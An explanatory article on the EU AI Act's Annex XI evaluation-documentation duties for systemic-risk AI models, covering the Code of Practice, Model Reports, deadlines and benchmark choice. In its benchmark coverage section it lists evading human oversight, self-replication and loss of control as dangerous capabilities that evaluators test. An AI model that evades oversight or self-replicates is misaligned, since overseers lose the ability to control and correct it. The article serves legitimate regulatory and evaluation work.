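# Evaluation documentation required by Annex XI of the EU AI Act for AI models with systemic risk

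## What the law requires and who must comply

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern finished products, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the large models on which companies build such products, including the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Any company that places one of these models on the EU market must keep technical documentation about it, with an exception for some open-source releases. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of that documentation.

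Section 1 of the Annex applies to all general-purpose AI models. Section 2 applies only to the most capable ones, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". It covers how the company evaluated the model, tried to make it misbehave, and adapted it, and how the software components fit together. The company must keep this documentation and give it to the regulator on request. An official who reads it should learn what the company did. Whether the official also learns how well the company did it depends first on the wording of the duty, which is short and leaves much open.

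### Which models and which companies

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Because this definition has no measurable threshold, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even if its training used 10^24 operations.

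The figure for the systemic-risk class is a hundred times higher. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A recital in *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the provisions, gives as examples of the designation criteria the quality or size of the training data set, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

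A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, the provider can use that notice to contest the presumption by arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider that disputes its classification therefore cannot safely delay the Section 2 documentation until the Commission replies.

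Training compute is a crude way to decide who must produce this documentation, and the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a compute threshold may miss smaller systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure while catching heavily trained models with little role in society. By their reasoning, a widely used model of modest size could escape Section 2 altogether. Designation partly addresses this problem because its criteria include the number of users, but they point out that it still depends on a definition of systemic risk limited to the most advanced models.

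The duty falls on the provider. The current Act, reproduced with markup in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. The duty applies whether or not the provider is based in the EU. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The Commission counts access through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app. It also counts purely internal use if the company needs the model for processes essential to a product or service it offers to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU.

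Companies that modify someone else's model rarely become providers. Under the Commission's threshold, a company that fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, the Commission generally asks it to document only the modification, including any new training data.

The regulator is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the AI Office in the Act is a reference to the Commission. Only the Commission can enforce Chapter V. National authorities that need a provider's documentation for their own supervisory work can ask the AI Office to request it for them.

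### What Article 53 and Annex XI ask for

Article 53(1)(a) requires every provider to "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation of the model", according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The documentation must cover the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation, and include "at a minimum" the information in Annex XI. Its stated purpose is to be available to the AI Office or a national authority on request. A provider can thus breach the duty before anyone asks for the documentation, by having none or by letting it go out of date.

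Section 1 of *Annex XI* is mostly a description of the product and how the provider made it. It covers the tasks for which the provider intends the model, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats of input and output, and the licence. It goes on to the training process and the reasons for the main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, the computing power, and the energy consumption. Evaluation results do not appear in this list, although Article 53 itself requires them from every provider. Section 2 therefore does not introduce the recording of results. It adds an account of how the provider arrived at them, and two further subjects:

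1. **Evaluation.** The provider gives a "detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results". It may have used "available public evaluation protocols and tools" or other methods. The strategies must include criteria, metrics and "the methodology on the identification of limitations".
2. **Adversarial testing and adaptations.** Where applicable, the provider describes in detail the measures it put in place for "internal and/or external adversarial testing", that is, deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave. Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, is the Annex's example. The same item covers "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".
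3. **System architecture.** Where applicable, the provider describes in detail "how software components build or feed into each other" and how they integrate into the overall processing.

Each item requires a "detailed" description, but the Annex does not define how much detail is enough. It provides no template or worked example, and it lists no required fields beyond those in item 1. One provider could submit ten pages and another two hundred on the same tests, and both could claim to have complied.

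### Documenting a test and carrying it out

Article 55(1)(a) sets a separate duty for providers of systemic-risk models only. They must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024, an unofficial copy of the law). According to the accompanying recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, providers should evaluate in particular before they first place the model on the market. The rest of Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

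Article 55 requires testing to reflect the state of the art, but Section 2 of Annex XI does not. Item 1 of that section accepts results from public protocols or other methods. Suppose a provider checks its model's knowledge of biological weapons with one outdated multiple-choice test, then accurately and fully documents the test, its scoring and its weaknesses. The provider has arguably satisfied item 1 but almost certainly fallen short of Article 55. A provider that tested carefully but kept poor records could meet Article 55's testing standard and still fail item 1.

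The AI Office would look in the documentation required by Article 53 for signs that the evaluation required by Article 55 was inadequate. This gives a provider with weak tests a reason to describe them vaguely, which may breach Article 53 but makes a breach of Article 55 harder to detect. The Annex's requirement to explain how the provider identified limitations works against this incentive, because an honest explanation exposes the weak points of the testing.

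Article 53 also requires the provider to inform two other audiences about the model. Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider must supply information, without waiting for a request, to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. This information must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets out the minimum elements, which the Commission outlines as intended tasks, technical requirements for integration, input and output formats, and training data. That outline does not include evaluation results, though a company would probably need some of them to understand the model's limitations. Under Article 53(1)(d), the provider must also publish a summary of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office.

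Article 53 does not require providers to publish their Section 2 documentation. When the AI Office obtains it, the confidentiality rules of Article 78 apply, including to trade secrets. The system cards that many companies publish with new models, which describe tests and safeguards, are therefore separate documents and may contain much less than the documentation the AI Office can request.

### How far the qualifiers reach

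Article 53 requires the documentation to contain "at a minimum" the information listed in the Annex. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) likewise describes the contents of the annexes as a "minimal set of elements". A provider that has answered every item may therefore still owe more, particularly on the training and testing process, which Article 53 names directly. It is unclear how much more, but a provider cannot justify omitting something the Article itself requires on the ground that the Annex did not list it.

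Every provider of a systemic-risk model must describe its evaluation strategies and results, because item 1 lacks the phrase "where applicable" that begins items 2 and 3. The phrase does not allow a provider to leave adversarial testing out of item 2 because it did none. Article 55 requires these providers to carry out adversarial testing, so there should always be something to describe. The phrase has more effect on the rest of item 2. The recital on Article 55 allows internal or independent external testing, as appropriate, so a provider that used only its own staff would have no external testing to describe. Similarly, the description of system architecture in item 3 may have little content if a provider releases a bare model with no software around it.

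The third phrase is the most open to dispute. The opening sentence of Section 1 requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", but Section 2 has no opening sentence, only a heading and three items. If the phrase also applies to Section 2, a provider just above the 10^25 threshold could justify a less detailed account of its evaluations than the provider of a far larger model. Otherwise, "detailed" applies equally to every model with systemic risk, and the accounts should differ in length only because some providers ran more tests or built more complicated systems.

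I think the qualifier in Section 1, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", does not apply to Section 2. The phrase appears within Section 1, and the drafters of Section 2 used a different qualifier, "where applicable", for items 2 and 3. There are reasons to read it the other way, though I find the wording a stronger guide. Section 2 lists "additional information" for the same technical documentation that Section 1 describes, and it would be odd for one document to follow two standards of proportion. The recitals also refer to "proportionate transparency measures" in general.

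Any model in the class has a high risk profile by definition, so a provider could invoke the phrase to dispute how much detail an item requires, but not to omit the item. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new scholarly commentary on these provisions, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential ones "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such questions authoritatively. Until it does, the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own interpretation.

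### Open-source models, amendments and dates

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source providers from the documentation duties. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish its parameters along with information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so a company that publishes the weights of such a model (the numerical values that training produces) must still keep the full Section 2 documentation. This makes sense because outsiders can use the weights to run their own tests, but cannot learn from them which tests the developer ran before release or what it found.

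Under Article 53(6), the Commission can amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments" by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require a new act of Parliament and Council. A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three months. Under Article 53(5), the Commission can also set methods of measurement and calculation that make documentation "comparable and verifiable". That provision refers "in particular" to computing power and energy consumption, which may leave room for methods that cover evaluation results as well.

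*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 but did not change Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XI. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Its only change to Chapter V is to how the Commission assesses codes of practice, the voluntary codes by which providers can show that they comply. The law firm Steptoe likewise advises in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) that the obligations for general-purpose models continue without suspension or delay.

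Providers have had to produce this documentation since 2 August 2025, but those whose models were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement, including through fines, since 2 August 2026.

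## Following the Code of Practice or another route

Annex XI has no template, so a provider must decide how to show that its documentation meets the Act. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow it to rely on a code of practice or use other adequate means. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on its website on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and it contains the commitment on the documentation required by Section 2 of Annex XI.

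### What signing changes

To join the Code, someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, signs a form, and the company can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In return, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company adheres to the Code. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says in its guidelines that it may treat commitments a company has implemented as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine, but it does not promise a reduction.

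The main benefit of signing the Code of Practice for Section 2 documentation is probably predictability, because a signatory at least knows which text the regulator will assess it against.

Following the Code gives providers limited protection. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in the statement of objectives of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Harmonised standards, the technical norms that will eventually replace the Code, would give providers a legal presumption of conformity, which the Code does not. The European Commission also initially treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith, but this leniency ended when its power to impose fines began in August 2026.

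Signing also commits a company to specific actions by specific dates where the Act is silent. A signatory promises to send the AI Office a long report before anyone asks for it, to bring in outside testers in most cases, and to hold a model back until it has judged the risks acceptable. The Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations beyond the Act, which is formally right because the fines attach to the Act. Still, a company that objects to one of these promises, or that already keeps good records in another format, has a reason not to sign.

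The Commission expects providers that have not signed the Code to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" against the Code. The Code therefore remains the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. These companies may also face more requests for information and for access to the model, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, sees the Code used as a benchmark in the AI Office's first formal requests, sent in August 2026. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Taken literally, that goes further than the Act, which requires non-signatories to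 comply with its Articles, not with the Code's chapters.

The choice is not permanent. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. The Commission could also approve the Code by implementing act, giving it general validity across the EU, and a company that had declined to sign could then no longer treat it as optional.

### Who has signed

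Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories. By September it listed 21, plus xAI, which signed one chapter. Eight small firms, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had been added. The Commission does not explain the departures on its page.

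Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on the September list. Meta is not, having declined to sign in 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and all other Chinese developers are also absent. If any of the absent companies places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, it owes the same Section 2 documentation as OpenAI, but it must show by means other than the code that the documentation is adequate.

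The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many companies keep Section 2 documentation under the Code. Only a few providers have models in the systemic-risk class. A provider without such a model may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, and the public list does not show which signatories have one.

### The case of xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission notes beside the list that xAI must therefore show compliance with the obligations on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means. On a quick reading that could seem to take in the whole of Annex XI, because both of its Sections fall under Article 53(1)(a), the duty to keep technical documentation.

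Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the Code kept by one of its vice-chairs. The introduction to its Transparency chapter assigns Section 1 of Annex XI to that chapter and Section 2 to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter. xAI can therefore rely on the Code to document its evaluations and adversarial testing, but it needs its own method for the Section 1 entries and for the information that Annex XII requires for companies building on the model.

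The simplest method would be to compare existing documentation with the Model Documentation Form in the Transparency chapter and identify what is missing. A company can use the form as a checklist without signing the Code. xAI would have slightly less to add, because Measure 10.1 already requires a detailed description of the model's architecture, which is a Section 1 entry.

The split could still make it harder for an official to judge the quality of the tests. The official would need to check, for example, whether test questions leaked into the training data, which would inflate the model's scores. That check requires both the test results, which belong to the part of the documentation where xAI follows the Code, and the account of the training data, which belongs to the part where it does not. The AI Office may have to ask more questions to get the training data account in a usable form.

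### Measure 10.1 beside Annex XI

Measure 10.1 commits signatories to draw up four descriptions, keep them up to date and provide them to the AI Office on request. These descriptions do not correspond one-to-one with the three items in Section 2 of Annex XI.

| Subject | Annex XI, Section 2 | Measure 10.1 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Strategies and results, with criteria, metrics and the methodology for identifying limitations | Evaluations conducted under the chapter, with their results and strategies |
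| Adversarial testing | Measures for internal or external testing, where applicable | No separate entry; the chapter treats red teaming as a kind of model evaluation |
| Model adaptations | Alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable | No entry, except where an adaptation is also a safeguard |
| Software around the model | How components build on each other and fit into the overall processing, where applicable | The same for AI systems that integrate the model, as far as the signatory knows |
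| Model architecture | No entry (Section 1 covers it) | Detailed description |
| Safeguards | No entry under that name | Detailed description of those implemented |

The Code does not mention criteria, metrics or the methodology for identifying limitations, but signatories should still include all three in their documentation. Annex XI makes them part of an evaluation strategy, and the drafters name Article 53(1)(a) as a legal basis for the commitment, so "strategies" in Measure 10.1 most naturally means what it means in the Annex. A provider that left them out would be relying on the AI Office to interpret the Code separately from the law it implements.

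Measure 10.1 covers evaluations conducted "pursuant to this Chapter", which deals with systemic risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Item 1 of Section 2 of Annex XI has no such limit, so a provider's tests of factual accuracy or of performance in different languages arguably belong in the legal documentation even if they fall outside Measure 10.1. The chapter also commits signatories to run lighter tests during development, for example each time training reaches a certain amount of computing power. Measure 10.1 covers those tests too, so a signatory that keeps only its final results before release has not met it.

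The omission of model adaptations is the largest gap. The signatory describes fine-tuning when it serves as a safeguard, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning that makes a model better at programming or long tasks is not a safeguard, yet it can change the risks considerably. The Annex requires a detailed description of alignment and fine-tuning in general, but the closest equivalent in the Code is a high-level account of the training method in the Model Report.

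The Code's requirement on the software around the model uses almost the same words as the Annex, but it applies to the AI systems that integrate the model, and only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". This limit is reasonable where thousands of other companies build on a model through an API, because the provider cannot know what each of them has added. It does not excuse a company from documenting its own chatbot or coding agent, whose design it knows in full.

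Annex XI does not specify whether the required detail varies with the model. Under a recital in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories should document and report more thoroughly where the systemic risks are greater. A signatory with a less risky model can cite that recital to defend a shorter account, but the recital cannot change what the Annex requires.

Measure 10.1 adds a duty with no counterpart in Section 2. Signatories must keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment. They must also record why they chose a particular best practice or newer method if they rely on it to meet the Code. They need not keep these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. These records may be the most useful documents for judging the quality of an assessment, because they can show which options a company considered and why it rejected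 some. Allowing companies to compile them later carries a risk, because a justification written after a request is weaker evidence than one written at the time of the decision.

### The Model Report

Providers send the Section 2 documentation to the AI Office only on request. Signatories must also write a Safety and Security Model Report, which they send without waiting for a request. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the documents that providers submit through EU SEND, the Commission's secure transfer platform. The list includes Model Reports and non-signatories' accounts of how they intend to comply, but not the Annex XI documentation.

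The two also differ in purpose. Section 2 documentation describes what the provider did. In a Model Report the provider has to argue that the model is safe enough to release, and Measures 7.1 to 7.7 set out how:

- **7.1** covers the model itself: its architecture and capabilities, how people use it, its versions, and how the provider intends it to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything).
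- **7.2** requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed.
- **7.3** covers the risk assessment, including evaluation results, along with the safeguards and security measures and a high-level outline of the next six months of development.
- **7.4** adds any available reports by outside testers and security reviewers, or a justification for having no outside testers.
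- **7.5** covers developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a model whose written reasoning humans can no longer follow easily.
- **7.6** and **7.7** govern updates and delivery.

A provider can write up its tests once and use the text in both the Model Report and the documentation, but the report does not replace the documentation. The report concentrates on systemic risk and can be brief on the model's architecture, which Measure 10.1 requires in detail. An AI Office official who has read the report can request the Section 2 documentation on the points where the report's argument looks weak. If the provider has not signed the Code, the official has only whatever the company has reported under its own method to start from. The Commission's guidelines expect "proactive reporting" from every provider of a systemic-risk model but do not specify what it must contain.

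### Deadlines and retention

Suppose a signatory releases its most capable model on Monday 1 March 2027. Its Safety and Security Framework is the standing document that sets out how it assesses and reduces risks. The company must give the Framework final internal approval by 15 February, two weeks before release, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model has systemic risk. It must then give the AI Office access to the Framework within five business days of the approval.

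The company must submit the Model Report by 1 March, the day of release, and may redact it only where national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, here by 22 March, provided it submits an interim report without delay. The interim report needs to include only the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and the wider changes in risk (Measure 7.5). The public could therefore be using the model for three weeks while the AI Office has the company's argument that it is safe enough but not the full test results. The chapter does not require the company to wait for the AI Office's reaction to either report before release.

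After release, the company must update the report within a "reasonable amount of time" when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Such grounds include a serious incident, a material change in how people use the model, or new evidence that an earlier evaluation poorly reflected the model's real behaviour. But if the company itself changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, for instance by giving it new tools, it must finish both a full risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change.

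Providers give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of approving it internally, so the Office may learn of a change after users already have it. Providers can also use the 15-day delay for updates. Each updated report includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

Even without such an event, a company's most capable models need an updated report at least every six months, which in this example means by about 1 September 2027. The company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

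Under Measure 10.1, the company must keep the Section 2 documentation much longer, for at least ten years after release, which here means until March 2037. The measure does not specify whether this includes superseded versions. Under the Transparency chapter, signatories keep earlier versions of the Section 1 documentation for the same ten years. A company that overwrote its evaluation description after each update could claim that its file was current, but an official could no longer tell what the company knew when it released the model. Keeping dated versions of both parts avoids this problem and takes little effort.

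### Reductions for smaller companies and "similarly safe" models

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and small mid-caps (companies in the next size class up), may include less detail in the Model Report to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. They can also ask the AI Office for support in arranging outside evaluations. Measure 10.1 contains no such reduction, so a small company with a systemic-risk model must provide the four descriptions in full, subject only to the general principle of proportionality.

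A different set of reductions applies to models that a signatory judges "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The signatory makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. It first needs a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with its Model Report received by the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Code assumes that signatories know their own models well enough.

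The new model then has to pass three tests for the risk in question:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from measurement error and small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The signatory knows of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

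If a model passes the comparison with a reference model for a given risk, the signatory need not use independent external evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers access for monitoring after release. If the model passes for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates. The signatory must still produce the Model Report, which must justify the comparison on each criterion, and the Section 2 documentation. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

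The arrangement makes sense for a smaller or cheaper variant of a model that the company has already assessed thoroughly. Its weak point is the exception that lets models from before July 2025 serve as references even though the AI Office has received no Model Report on them. A chain of comparisons could then rest on a model whose original tests the AI Office has never seen. The exception should matter less as capabilities rise, because a model that clearly outperforms its reference does not qualify for the arrangement.

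### Guidance from the AI Office

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets Commitment 8 in legal detail and includes a checklist. Commitment 8 covers who within a company is responsible for managing risk. As of early December 2026, no comparable publication appears to exist on Commitment 7 or Measure 10.1. The AI Office has also issued technical instructions for submitting files through EU SEND and reported on a workshop about qualifications for outside testers in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

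The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. Its third meeting covered risk forecasting and harmful manipulation, according to the CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The fourth, on 17 July 2026, covered monitoring after release and copyright, according to the CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Neither account mentions the format of Section 2 documentation.

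The October report's method for interpreting the Code is still useful. It starts with the ordinary wording, then considers the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. Applied to Measure 10.1, this method favours the fuller reading, in which criteria, metrics and limitations belong in the file because the Annex behind the measure requires them. A signatory can follow that reading now by using the three items of Section 2 as headings and adding the architecture, the safeguards and the record of key decisions from the Code.

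## Describing the evaluation strategy

Item 1 of Section 2 of *Annex XI* gives officials their best chance to judge how well a provider tested its model. It requires criteria, metrics and a "methodology on the identification of limitations" as well as results, so a list of test names with scores does not satisfy it.

The Annex does not define "criteria", which could mean the rules for scoring an answer or the result at which the provider would consider the model too risky. A provider should document both, because an official needs the scoring rules to understand what a score of 60% means and the risk criterion to tell whether that score makes the model too risky. The word "methodology" in the phrase about limitations suggests that the provider must explain how it searched for weaknesses in its tests, as well as list those it found, so simply admitting that benchmarks are imperfect would not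 be enough.

### Public and private tests

Item 1 accepts methods other than public protocols, so a provider may describe tests that nobody outside the company has seen. Whether it can rely on such tests alone depends on the stricter wording of Article 55(1)(a), which calls for "standardised protocols".

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a protocol as the full set of procedures in an evaluation, including how items are chosen, prompts are formatted and outputs are scored. Because a protocol is distinct from the test questions, any of these procedures can follow a shared standard while the questions stay secret. The network recommends keeping questions or answers private so that they do not leak into training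 data.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also leaves room for private tests. Its examples of evaluation methods include stand-in tests for classified material, which can hardly be public. To show that its results are reproducible, a signatory can securely give the AI Office the test data, code and methods. On this reading, a provider may rely entirely on private questions if it runs them by recognised procedures and lets the AI Office inspect them. A provider whose procedures are also private and unlike anyone else's would find it hard to call them "standardised".

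Using only well-known public tests is also risky. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which "goes beyond best practice", so a benchmark every company already runs may fall short of that standard.

### Starting from a risk scenario

Under Measure 2.2 of the Code, signatories develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. A useful scenario specifies who causes the harm, what they already know, what the model adds and what happens as a result. For example, "a criminal group without a specialist uses the model to break into hospital software" shows the team which skills to measure and what help the attackers would have, while "cyber misuse" is too vague to guide the choice of a test.

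The NAAIMES guidance calls the thing to be measured the construct. Evaluators should define it precisely before the test, state what they have left out, and measure its parts separately. In the hospital example, finding a flaw and writing a working attack are different skills, and one combined score could hide that a model excels at the first and fails at the second. The French institute in the network also advises evaluators to settle first which decision the work will inform and which results would change it, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

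Teams often work in the opposite order, running a benchmark they have already installed and then writing a scenario that it seems to fit. An official can detect this when the scenario mentions steps that no test covers, or when every scenario matches a popular benchmark.

### Choosing the kind of test

The Code's examples of evaluation methods include question sets, automated tasks, simulations and human uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model. The Code also requires some open-ended testing, with no fixed list of tasks, to find unexpected behaviour.

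Evaluators can reasonably start with cheap tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., *Science*, 2026) recommends a tiered approach. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed under real conditions, so the evaluator can stop there. If the model does well or the result is unclear, the evaluator moves to more realistic and expensive tests.

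They illustrate this with three sets of cybersecurity tests. In HonestCyberEval, researchers plant a flaw in code and show the model that code, including the vulnerable lines. Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger because a real attacker gets no such help. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but it takes considerable effort to set up. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most to run. A provider that used only HonestCyberEval and reported a high score would have learned little about the risk, and a provider that started with CyberGym might have spent far more than it needed to.

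Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research relies too heavily on fixed benchmarks and red teaming. They want evaluators to measure how much more harm a user can do with the model than with conventional tools. This measure is closer to what a risk scenario describes, so a provider that uses automated tests instead should explain why they are an adequate substitute. The NAAIMES guidance warns that teams that automate their evaluations may drift towards testing skills a machine can score and away from those they care about. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

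### What public benchmarks cover

In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues measured how far common public benchmarks cover the Code's list of dangerous capabilities. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests. On a sample of 597 questions, its capability labels agreed substantially with those of human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

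| Capability in the Code | Questions found |
|---|---|
| Processing several modalities, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 |
| Control of physical systems | 277 |
| Use of tools | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
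| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Serious infringement of fundamental rights | Not assessed |

The study does not cover the last row because it used a list of 13 capabilities, and the final Code has 14. Even the largest figure is misleading, because most of the 9,502 questions only describe pictures or diagrams in words and so do not test whether a model can process images.

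The study makes the coverage look worse than it was. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio, a biology test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, according to the study's own survey. The six benchmarks they included mainly measure general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and bias, so one would expect few questions about weapons. The study does show that a provider cannot document its assessment of systemic risk with popular general benchmarks alone.

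Other work fills some of the gaps. BountyBench and CyberGym, which had already been published, offer realistic public cybersecurity tasks that the study did not count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now tests skills relevant to AI research, one of the capabilities with no questions. There is less evidence for evading oversight and self-replication. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, says that safety benchmarks for all four of the Code's specified risks, including loss of control, are still in development. The NAAIMES guidance leaves out tests of AI agents and of models' tendencies, which matter most for loss of control. Providers therefore have to build much of this testing themselves. A table in the documentation matching each of the 14 capabilities to its tests would show an official which ones they have not covered.

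### Choosing a metric

Once a team has its tasks, it needs a metric to summarise the results. The simplest is the share of tasks solved. METR's time horizon is more ambitious, and its history shows how much a provider has to explain about a metric.

METR gives people and models the same tasks and measures difficulty by the time skilled people need. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR updated the chart and added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that capabilities relevant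 to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

A reader could take a horizon of 12 hours to mean that a model can do 12 hours of a person's work. The figure supports a much narrower claim, and a provider that uses the metric should state at least these limits:

- **Reliability.** Half of the attempts at that length fail. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may not mind, but one whose first failure alerts the victim would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon at 99% success would need many more tasks, and very short ones.
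- **Type of task.** Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, where a program can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported.
- **Choice of tasks.** In January 2026, METR (2026) changed its pool of tasks. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed.
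- **Uncertainty at the top.** Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved so much of the test that few tasks remained to tell it apart from a stronger one.

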